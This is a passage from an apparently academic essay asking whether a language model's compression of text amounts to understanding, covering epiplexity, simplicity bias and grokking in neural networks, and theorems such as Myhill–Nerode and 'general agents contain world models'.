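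In a harder version of the task, the model had to predict the output of a scrambling rule without seeing some of the input bits. With $h$ bits hidden, the loss eventually fell to $h$ bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed grew exponentially with $h$. The researchers think the model's behaviour is consistent with trying all $2^h$ possible values of the hidden bits and discarding those that don't fit.

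So Sutskever is right that predicting a text can require more than producing it did. But these models were trained only on puzzles, and the hidden information affected a large share of their predictions. In a detective novel, the hidden information may have very little effect on the total loss. A good language model can compress a novel of 100,000 words to roughly half a million bits, and picking the murderer from five equally likely suspects saves 2.3 bits. Across 100,000 such novels, identifying the murderer every time would save only about 230,000 bits, which would fit into some 64,000 weights by Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity. If a skill for solving murders took up more space than that and helped with nothing else, the shortest description of the novels would leave it out.

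Sutskever could reply that such a skill would also help to predict other text. Knowing why people lie helps to predict court reports, gossip and the suspects' answers earlier in the novel. That is a good reason to expect a model that predicts well to know something about motives, but it doesn't follow that the model can combine this knowledge to solve a particular case.

### Measuring the structure in data

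The same paper introduces *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. To define it, take the program $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$ while running within a time limit $T$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \big\}.$$

The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length of that program in bits. The other term is the information that still looks random to the observer. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than the short one that gives heads and tails equal chances, even though nobody can shorten the record of the tosses.

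This separation also helps with an older complaint about Chaitin. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that he accepts too narrow a range of descriptions, since the measure behind his argument was meant to describe randomness. Someone who knows that a coin is fair arguably understands all there is to understand about a record of its tosses, even though they can't reproduce the record.

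An experiment with chess games suggests that better compression need not mean more useful learning. One group of models was trained on lists of moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, and so to compress, because the model had to infer how the players might have reached it, but it also raised the estimated epiplexity. After further training, both groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first group was much better at judging which side had the advantage.

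More structure doesn't always mean deeper understanding either. The researchers trained transformers to predict the result of applying a simple rule many times to a row of cells. Models that had to give the result directly learned more and more about the patterns that formed, and their epiplexity rose. With enough computation, writing out the intermediate rows worked better, and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the model had learned the simple rule itself.

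For natural data, the estimates were highest for web text, lower for chess and lowest for small images, where more than 99% of the information looked random. This fits the observation that training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images. But epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so we can't tell from a high figure for text how much of the structure concerns the world rather than the wording.

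### Compression without apparent understanding

A zip program shortens a file partly by replacing repeated phrases with pointers to earlier copies. It also gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. It can compress a physics textbook this way without any information about physics.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program is still sensitive to some structure, namely which strings recur and which symbols are common. The stenographer likewise has to notice patterns in Brahe's notation. They call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same records by exploiting very different patterns.

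Even crude patterns can carry information about a text's subject. In 2023 Zhiying Jiang and colleagues used gzip to sort texts by topic. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of a text, their measure of the distance between two texts is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

where $xy$ is one text followed by the other. Suppose that two articles compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they share many phrases, the pair might compress to 650 bytes, giving a distance of 0.5. With little in common, they might need 880, giving 0.96. The method labels a new article according to the nearest articles whose topics it already has.

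Jiang and colleagues reported that classifying texts with gzip, a file compressor, and a nearest-neighbour rule worked about as well as trained neural networks on several tests. Other researchers soon found that the code had scored ties too generously, but the corrected method still did far better than chance. The method has domain information, since its answers indicate whether an article is about sport or business. But it gets this information from shared strings of letters and represents nothing about how a match or a company works.

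Large n-gram models show that prediction can also succeed with hardly any compression. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built one from 5 trillion tokens of text. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the collection, then predicts the token that followed it there. It predicted 47% of tokens correctly in text written by people, without any grasp of the subject. The model has to keep the entire collection, so its description is enormous.

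Logic provides a different kind of example. The *Sheffer stroke*, written $A \uparrow B$, means "not both A and B". It can replace "and", "or", "not" and every other connective of basic logic. In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom using only this symbol is enough to derive the rules for all of them. But "A or B" becomes

$$(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B),$$

and "A if and only if B" needs twelve letters instead of two. In 1993 the philosopher Paul Humphreys used such systems to argue that a more unified theory can be harder to understand.

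Queloz and Beckmann answer that Nicod's system is shorter, but every piece of reasoning written in it gets longer, so the total description may grow. This reply isn't quite enough, because anyone can add a few definitions that turn the usual connectives into abbreviations. The total length is then nearly the same as before, but finding out what follows from the axiom is still just as laborious. Queloz and Beckmann also say that people need models they can manipulate in thought, which explains the difficulty better, because length alone doesn't measure how much work it takes to use a theory.

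Wilkenfeld makes usefulness to a person part of his definition of understanding. He recalls a fellow student who memorized a proof about a Sheffer-stroke system for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. Wilkenfeld also considers someone who shortens a proof by spotting runs of similar symbols and memorizing the rest. He says this wouldn't improve their understanding, but that people hardly ever compress this way, whereas a computer might. His defence therefore depends on human limitations. It gives no reason to think a language model's compression amounts to understanding, because a language model may well be able to use patterns that no person would.

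### Blurry copies

The title of Chiang's essay compares ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang begins with a German company whose photocopier altered a floor plan in 2013. Three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored a single image for labels it classed as similar. This was worse than a smudge because the incorrect labels were readable. Chiang thinks a language model's invented facts arise in much the same way.

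He also suggests that losing the exact words makes a model look more intelligent. If a student repeats a textbook word for word, we suspect they memorized it, but if they put it in their own words, we assume they understand it. A model that can't store the exact words has to rephrase them, which gives the same impression of understanding.

Kelly adds in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that compression can preserve the patterns of a well-supported claim but lose its connection to the evidence. A model can write a sentence that reads like a report of a particular study but isn't based on one.

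In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin regards the loss of detail more favourably. A perfect copy keeps every incidental detail of the original, so two recordings of the same song may have almost no bits in common. Discarding the details that don't matter for some purpose makes similar things more alike, so a system can treat a new case like the old ones it resembles. Conklin therefore asks whether the compression has preserved the right structure. A JPEG keeps what the human eye notices, and training keeps what helps predict the next token.

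An argument about what the best compression would contain applies to an actual model only if training finds compressions of that kind. Chiang's example of compressing a file of sums by including a calculator shows why. If the rule for addition took 2,000 bits to state and saved 10 bits on every sum, including it would shorten the description of any text with more than 200 sums. The web contains far more than that, so its shortest description would include the rule. If Chiang was right that GPT-3 had only a rough approximation of addition, then its training had not found the shortest description, or come close to it on arithmetic.

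### Which structure the compression reflects

Queloz and Beckmann say that we should ask what structure a language model's compression reflects, rather than whether the model "merely compresses". That structure can lie between surface patterns in words and facts about the world. A model that has captured English grammar represents text at a much deeper level than one that counts neighbouring words, though neither needs to represent anything about planets.

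This is a sensible way to put the question, but it doesn't justify step 4. Queloz and Beckmann themselves write that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". If every compression reflects some structure, then we can infer only that a model that compresses text has found some regularities. In that modest sense, a zip program understands which strings recur, and it is uncontroversial that language models understand at least as much.

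*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a simple case in which a network compresses data accurately without containing the structure that generated it. Freeborn invented a landscape with a central peak, ripples and a crater, with its height given by a formula of cosines and exponentials. A small network was trained on 262,144 points from a grid and reproduced the landscape well with 697 weights, or one for every 376 points. But a network of this type builds its surface from flat pieces and contains no cosines. Far enough outside the grid, its surface must continue in straight lines, even though the real landscape keeps rippling.

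Unlike a table, the network shares its weights across many points. It also has domain information, since anyone could find the peak and the crater from its outputs. But its size and accuracy don't show that it has separate parts for the peak, the crater and the ripples, as the formula does.

A defender of step 4 can say that language models face a much harder test, because they compress many kinds of text about the same things. Shorthand for Brahe's tables is useless for a sailor's diary or a Chinese almanac, but the movements of Venus affect all three, so a model of those movements could save bits in each. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about Newton, whose laws cover moons, comets and tides as well as planets, and so describe the whole collection more briefly than separate rules would.

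This is the best argument for thinking that compression favours facts about the world, and it explains why a large and varied training text should matter. But it doesn't settle which description of those facts a system will use. Ancient astronomers described the planets' paths with circles that moved on other circles, and with enough circles they could have matched any path as closely as they liked. The shortest description would use an ellipse, but a system that used circles would also do well in every kind of text.

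Freeborn argues that research on language models has to settle two separate questions: whether the models understand human language, and whether that gives them an understanding of the world. Better compression of text could reflect a better understanding of either the language or the world.

### How models and people group things

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models compress information with how people sort things into categories. It used psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fitted a category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a bat. The combined data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

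The researchers took the vectors for these words from more than 40 models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion weights. They used *k*-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as people had used. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored about 0.45 against the human categories using vectors from the models' input layers, and about 0.55 using vectors from each model's best layer. Size didn't explain the differences. BERT, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, and much older and simpler word vectors did about as well as recent models.

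The models matched people's views less closely on which members of a category were typical. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.15 for most models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT.

To study the trade-off between compression and meaning, they gave each way of grouping the items a score:

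$$\mathcal{L} = \text{complexity} + \beta \times \text{distortion}.$$

*Complexity* is the information that an item's group provides about which item it is. With 1,024 items in 32 equal groups, this is five bits. *Distortion* is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and $\beta$, which Shani and colleagues set to 1, sets the weight of distortion in the score. Using fewer groups reduces complexity but puts less similar items together. A lower score is better, and the groups made from the models' vectors always scored lower than the human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories to keep finer shades of meaning.

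The comparison favours the models, however. Distortion depends on distances between the models' own vectors, and *k*-means groups the vectors to make those distances small. People didn't base their categories on these vectors, so it would be surprising if human categories scored better. The weak correlations with typicality are more convincing evidence of a difference, though vectors for single words don't capture all the information a model has when it reads a sentence about robins.

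They also found that the scores had no clear relation to performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (the correlation was −0.20), so models with more compact groups of words were not reliably more competent. This is a problem for anyone who treats compactness of any kind as a measure of understanding, but less of one for Sutskever, whose claim is about how well a model compresses text.

### Understanding that resists a short statement

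The identity view also faces the opposite objection, that people can understand things they cannot summarize. Aristotle thought that a wise person judges particular cases well without following explicit rules. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex often cannot say how they do it, and a chess grandmaster may see that a position is strong before they can explain why.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that someone can have a mental model without being able to put it into words. The wise person hasn't memorized every past dilemma, and their ability to judge new ones is evidence that they have compressed their experience. People prefer understanding that fits into a few principles partly because they need to show others that they can be trusted and to teach what they know. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop *opaque understanding*,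 which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

The reply is plausible for the grandmaster, but it depends on the step that is disputed for language models. Someone could also handle a new dilemma by adjusting a remembered answer to a similar one, as Feldman and Zhang's networks labelled some new photographs with the help of a single similar photograph.

Understanding a single fact raises a similar worry. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, though she has compressed nothing. He answers that his definition only compares how well people understand something. His wife has been stuck in meetings herself and can infer much more from the same short explanation than his daughter can, so she understands his lateness better.

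Chaitin accepts that some facts can't be compressed. His example is Ω, the probability that a computer program eventually stops if each of its bits is chosen by a coin toss. Ω is a definite number, but any theory that determines $N$ of its binary digits must contain about $N$ bits, so the theory is no shorter than the digits it explains. Chaitin doesn't see this as an objection to his view, because he thinks the digits are true for no simpler reason and there is nothing about them to comprehend.

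Most of what language models deal with is less compressible than the motions of Kepler's planets but more compressible than the digits of Ω. Freeborn suggests that neural networks often have *fractured understanding*, made of many loosely unified pieces that are each reliable within their own area. Such a network could compress its data well and handle many new cases without representing the domain in the terms a scientist would use. Nobody can read a list of billions of weights and check which relations it describes, as an astronomer can with Kepler's laws.

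## Whether training favours simple solutions

A model can fit its training data without finding the shortest description of them, or the right one. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that assigns yes or no to each of the 128 strings of seven bits, and is trained on the answers for 64 of them. It could give any answers to the other 64 and still fit its training data, so 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion, functions fit equally well. (A *function* here is a complete assignment of answers to inputs, however the network computes them.) Most of these functions do no better than chance on the other 64 strings. Inferring structure from compression therefore also requires the premise that training tends to find simple functions among the many that fit, a tendency called *simplicity bias*.

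A network's design doesn't guarantee that training will choose a solution that works on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with one of the ten categories picked at random. A network with 1.6 million weights still learned the labels of all 50,000 training images, but it scored 9.8% on new images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network again learned every training label and scored about 86% on new images. On ImageNet, another network learned 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

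These networks had room to memorize their training labels, and they did so when there was nothing else to learn. So when the labels were real, something other than a lack of room must have led them to a solution that worked on new images. The standard techniques for discouraging memorization, such as a penalty on large weights, explain little of this success, since adding them raised the first network's score on new images only from about 86% to 89%.

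### The shortest program

The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program will print it. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes, such as how well a string compresses with methods like those in zip programs.

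The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reply, the *invariance theorem*. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. For a very large object, that difference hardly matters. But if the translator takes 10,000 bits, we can't use the theorem to tell which of two functions is simpler when each takes a few hundred bits.

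Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that there is no language-independent fact about which individual models are simple. Counting a model's adjustable numbers is no more reliable as a measure of simplicity. The formula sin(*αx*) has only one, *α*, but its digits can encode a yes-or-no list of any length, so the formula can match any such list at suitably placed points. A lookup table can therefore look like a formula with a single adjustable number.

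### Picking weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed that simplicity bias is already present before any training. Imagine setting all of a network's weights at random and recording which function it computes. Many different settings give the same function, and some functions come up far more often than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the probability of getting a function *f* satisfies roughly

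$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit. They acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't prove that networks are biased. It predicts only what the bias will look like if there is one.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which can compute almost any of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. When they set its parameters at random, some functions came up again and again, and all the common ones had low complexity. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion random settings would almost certainly never give the same function twice. According to the curve they fitted to the frequencies, the most common function should appear about once in every 89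 settings.

This matters because training searches through settings of the weights. If far more settings compute a simple function that fits the data than compute any particular complicated one, the search is more likely to end at the simple function. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume training picks roughly evenly among the settings that fit. Later comparisons between trained networks and random settings suggest this is approximately true.

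Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that nobody could change the bias much in the early experiments, so some other property might have explained why the networks generalized. Mingard and colleagues found that starting from larger random weights weakens the bias in one type of network. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. When the rule was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made considerably more mistakes. When it was very complex, all the networks did badly.

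Even the weakened bias was enormous by ordinary standards, since it made the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average one. It was still too weak because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the chance of getting *some* function of complexity $K$ is proportional to

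$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, a random setting is about a million times as likely to give a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20. The networks that generalized well were close to the $\alpha = 1$ case.

This is good evidence that simplicity bias helps networks generalize, because Mingard and colleagues changed the bias and saw performance change with it. Larger starting weights might affect training in other ways, but a calculation based on the bias alone predicted the main pattern of the results. Networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 followed the same trend. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks with so many weights generalize at all. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably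 comes from further biases that training introduces.

### Simple for a transformer

Language models are transformers, which differ from the plainer networks in those experiments. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured simplicity by average sensitivity, the quantity that makes parity hard for transformers. When weights were drawn at random from a wide range, transformers were much more likely than recurrent networks to compute functions of low sensitivity. Transformers also had lower sensitivity when both kinds of network were trained on 1,000 randomly labelled strings until they got every label right.

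Bhattamishra and colleagues then tested a task in which the answer was the parity of just 4 of the 40 bits in a string. Transformers learned the rule from 30,000 examples, even when up to a fifth of the training labels were false. With 10% false labels, they matched about 90% of the training labels, which suggests that they were following the rule and not the errors. Some began to memorize the errors after much more training. Recurrent networks matched every training label but did no better than chance on new strings. When the answer depended on all 40 bits, the recurrent networks learned the rule easily and the transformers struggled.

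The parity of all 40 bits is arguably simpler to state than the parity of a subset, because the rule doesn't have to specify which bits count. So the transformers' preference can't simply be for short programs. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that a function with low sensitivity has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a function with low Kolmogorov complexity can still have high sensitivity. Each type of network seems to act like its own programming language, in which some functions have short programs and others have long ones.

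Some of their results don't fit a general preference for low sensitivity. When the strings varied in length, transformers and recurrent networks did about equally well. On film reviews and similar texts, transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the preference makes transformers worse at learning the true function when the errors are in the inputs instead of the labels.

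Some evidence comes from language models themselves. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, devised simple languages for generating sequences of numbers, so they could measure the complexity of each sequence directly. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to simple sequences, and its larger and better versions favoured them more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, since people probably write simple sequences more often, but Goldblum and colleagues also found it in models with random, untrained weights.

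### Memorizing first and generalizing later

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described a delay in learning that they called *grokking*. They trained small transformers on problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. A network would train on some of the possible problems and soon get all of those right, while doing badly on the rest. After much more training, it would begin to get the rest right too.

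Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between two mechanisms in the same network. The memorizing mechanism forms quickly, while the general mechanism forms more slowly but can produce the same answers with smaller weights. Training often includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours mechanisms that work with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, but a rule needs the same weights however many examples it covers, so the general mechanism's advantage should grow with the amount of data.

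Mathematicians have found connections between small weights and short programs, though the two aren't the same. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the overall size of a network's weights to the size of a circuit of logic gates, and describes its own result as very similar in spirit.

A network with room to memorize its training answers does not always memorize them first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, networks were trained on half of the problems in division modulo 113. Those answers take about 43,000 bits, so a network would need about 55,000 weights to store them, at the paper's estimate of roughly 0.8 bits per weight. Networks with well over that capacity generalized immediately, with no memorizing phase.

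Learning speed predicted the size at which grokking began better than network capacity did. The researchers timed how long networks of each size took to learn division and how long they took to memorize an equivalent set of random labels. Larger networks did both faster, but their advantage was greater for memorizing. Across ten prime numbers, the size at which memorizing became faster than learning division closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too high. The researchers' formulas also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, but this was only roughly right, since they found five exceptions between 173 and 191.

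The smaller networks are evidence for the premise because they could have memorized the answers but went straight to a general solution. With larger networks, the outcome depended on when training stopped. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the general mechanism for modular addition starts forming before performance on new problems improves, so a network's behaviour can lag behind changes inside it. The networks in these experiments train on the same small set of examples many times, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once, so it is unclear how closely language model training resembles grokking.

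### Simple but wrong

Even if training favours simple solutions, the simplest one may be a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. One category always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to tell the categories apart. The networks relied on the digits alone. Swapping the photographs at random did not affect accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to about 50%, which is chance.

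A learner that always found the shortest description would use shortcuts too. Suppose that the right rule for some yes-or-no question takes 2,000 bits to state, while a cue that takes 100 bits gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. Recording which cases are exceptions costs about 0.0114 bits per example, so the cue gives a shorter total description until there are about

$$\frac{2{,}000 - 100}{0.0114} \approx 167{,}000$$

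examples. If the cue never fails in the training data, the right rule never catches up.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have puzzled engineers for decades, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features. It uses deliberately small networks to detect shortcuts in a dataset.

Whether simplicity leads to the right answer therefore depends on the data. According to one of the "no free lunch" theorems, every learner scores 50% on unseen yes-or-no cases when averaged over all possible labellings. Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data are far more compressible than random labels, so a bias towards simplicity suits them. They found that even networks designed for images were biased towards the correct labels over random ones in tabular data on subjects such as airline delays.

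Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the usual explanation of why networks generalize takes this match for granted. They know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to generalization without an assumption about the problem. Even the Occam bound is useful only if some short rule fits the data, and no mathematical argument can establish that one exists for a particular collection of text. Such a rule might exist because the world is orderly or because people collect and organize data in orderly ways. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the explanation may differ from one subject to another.

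### Simple answers from complicated weights

Training can also miss a short solution that does exist. Shaw and colleagues used a program to construct transformer weights that compute parity. These weights took about 870 bits to describe and gave the right answer for every string tested, including strings longer than those in training. Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers from random starting weights:

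| Weights | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | 870 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained to be accurate and short to describe | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Trained only to be accurate | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |

The shorter solution generalized better, as we would expect from step 4 of the argument. But even with a penalty for long descriptions, training didn't find it and ended with a description over 3,000 times as long. Parity is unusually hard for transformers, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks. However, Shaw and colleagues had similar trouble with a much simpler network that only had to reproduce its input.

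A network that computes a simple function may still compute it in a complicated way. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's 128 answers, which fit in 128 bits. The network had more than 13,000 weights, so its answers leave the weights almost entirely undetermined. Simple functions are common among random networks because many different settings of the weights compute them. Some of those settings may have a separate part for each step of the rule, while others reach the same answers by a roundabout route, and a preference for simple functions doesn't distinguish between them.

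Weight decay affects which mechanism a network learns, because two networks that give the same answers can have weights of different sizes. It favours the mechanism that needs smaller weights, which might be the one whose parts match the domain. But it would not favour a mechanism that does arithmetic in decimal over one that does it in binary if both needed weights of the same size.

Of the four conclusions, simplicity bias supports shared computation most strongly, especially when a network has room for every training answer and counting therefore can't rule out a table. Such a network could use a table for those inputs, but a preference for simple functions is a reason to expect that it often won't. The bias also supports domain information when the training data are varied enough that shortcuts fail and the simplest remaining function depends on facts about the subject. It supports structured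 representation much less strongly, because researchers have mostly measured the simplicity of what networks compute, and structured representation depends on how they compute it.

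## What theorems prove about a competent system's insides

Several theorems draw conclusions about a system's internal states from how well it performs, regardless of how it came to perform that way. Simplicity bias, by contrast, concerns how training arrives at a solution. If one of these theorems applied to language models, we could use their performance, rather than compression, to argue that they have structured representations.

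### A machine that keeps track of remainders

The clearest case is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. It applies to machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only their current internal state. For example, such a machine might read a binary number from left to right and report after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by 3.

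The machine must report no after reading 1 and after reading 10 (binary for 2). It can't be in the same state both times, because it would then respond identically to whatever came next. If the next digit is 1, the first number becomes 11 (binary for 3), which is divisible by 3, and the second becomes 101 (binary for 5), which isn't. So the machine needs two different states for these numbers and a third for numbers divisible by 3.

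In general, two strings can lead to the same state only if every continuation calls for the same answer after both. For this task, that means they leave the same remainder when divided by 3. However many states the machine can reach, they sort into three groups, one for each remainder, and each new digit moves the machine between groups in a fixed way:

| Remainder so far | After a 0 | After a 1 |
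|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

For example, a machine might have six states because it tracks the remainder on division by 6. Its states then form three groups: 0 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. The smallest machine that can do the same job has three states, and all three-state machines that do it are identical except for the names of their states.

This nearly establishes structured representation from behaviour alone. The groups correspond to remainders, the moves between them match the arithmetic, and putting the machine in a state from the wrong group would change at least one later answer. But the theorem applies only if the machine answers correctly on strings of every length, which no test can confirm.

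The groups may also have no counterpart in how the machine is built. Suppose the machine is a tree with a separate node for every string of up to ten digits, and each node stores the answer for its string. The 2,047 nodes sort into the same three groups, with the same moves between them, even though the nodes in a group have nothing in common except the answers stored at and below them. A finite machine that handles strings of every length can't be such a tree because it would run out of nodes. It has to reuse its states, so different strings share computation.

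### Machines that can reread their input

A transformer's attention can draw on all earlier positions, so the model doesn't have to fit all its input into one state. Two strings with the same remainder can therefore stay distinct inside the model for as long as it runs. We could call the whole text so far the model's state, but then the three groups are only groups of texts, and digits written on a sheet of paper fall into the same groups.

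A transformer could check divisibility by 3 without keeping a running remainder. The places in a binary number are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which are alternately one more and one less than a multiple of 3. A number is therefore divisible by 3 exactly when its count of 1s in odd places and its count in even places differ by a multiple of 3. The number 10101, or 21, has three 1s in odd places and none in even ones, so it passes. (Training might not find this method, since changing any digit of a multiple of 3 changes the answer, which is also what makes parity hard for transformers.)

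*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) examines such solutions in general. It proves that a transformer can imitate a step-by-step machine with far fewer layers than one per symbol. One layer can work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, the next can combine those pairs into fours, and so on, so about ten layers are enough for 1,024 symbols. Researchers have based tests of language models on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, but the theorem requires only that a correct transformer give the same answers after equivalent strings, not that its internal states be the same.

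### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a much broader claim about anything that keeps a system under control: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule, with one action for each state. Conant and Ashby interpret that rule as a model of the environment, but the rule could assign the same action to every state. Suppose a greenhouse loses heat at a steady rate, and a heater on its lowest setting exactly replaces it. A heater stuck on that setting regulates the temperature perfectly, so by this standard it counts as a model of the greenhouse.

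Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a new version of the theorem that covers these systems by interpreting a system's internal changes as updates to its beliefs about its environment. On their account, an observer imposes the model from outside, and it may be trivial. This resolves the apparent counterexamples, but because the theorem also covers cases as simple as the stuck heater, it can't help us tell which systems have structured representations.

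### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a more definite result by asking more of the system. Their theorem is about *agents*, systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. By a world model they mean an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
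- The agent sees exactly which state it is in, and has at least two actions to choose from.
- It follows a deterministic *policy*, a rule that picks an action from the agent's goal and its history so far.
- It can pursue sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. The number $n$ is the *depth* of the goal.
- Its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is its *failure rate*.

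To see how choices reveal probabilities, suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to push the door ten times and have it open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. It can't change the door's chance of opening, so it does best to commit to the more likely outcome.

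When $k$ is 2, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so the robot should choose "more than". When $k$ is 3, the door has a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the robot should choose "at most". The investigator sees the robot switch at 3 and divides 3 by ten to get 0.3. Only the robot's first action counts, so the investigator doesn't have to watch it push the door.

A less reliable robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 50%, it could choose either side when $k$ is 2 or 3, and the investigator's estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Goals that involve more pushes narrow the range. In general, if $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

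$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Quadrupling the depth roughly halves this bound. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same bound at a depth of 901, so even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a probability of 0.001, at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is nearly 0.005, so the agent may have no information that the event can happen.

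Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The result does not hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put any useful limit on the probabilities, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. The agent only needs to know which action is likelier to work. A robot would push a door if pushing worked 90% of the time and pulling 80%, and would also push if the figures were 2% and 1%.

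### Agents that can't see everything

Most real agents see only part of their surroundings. Many also act partly at random, and are good at some tasks and hopeless at others. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the approach to such agents by turning every prediction into a bet between two outcomes. Suppose that the likelier outcome has probability $\tfrac12 + m$, and that the agent bets on the other one a fraction $w$ of the time. The agent then falls short of the best possible success rate by the fraction

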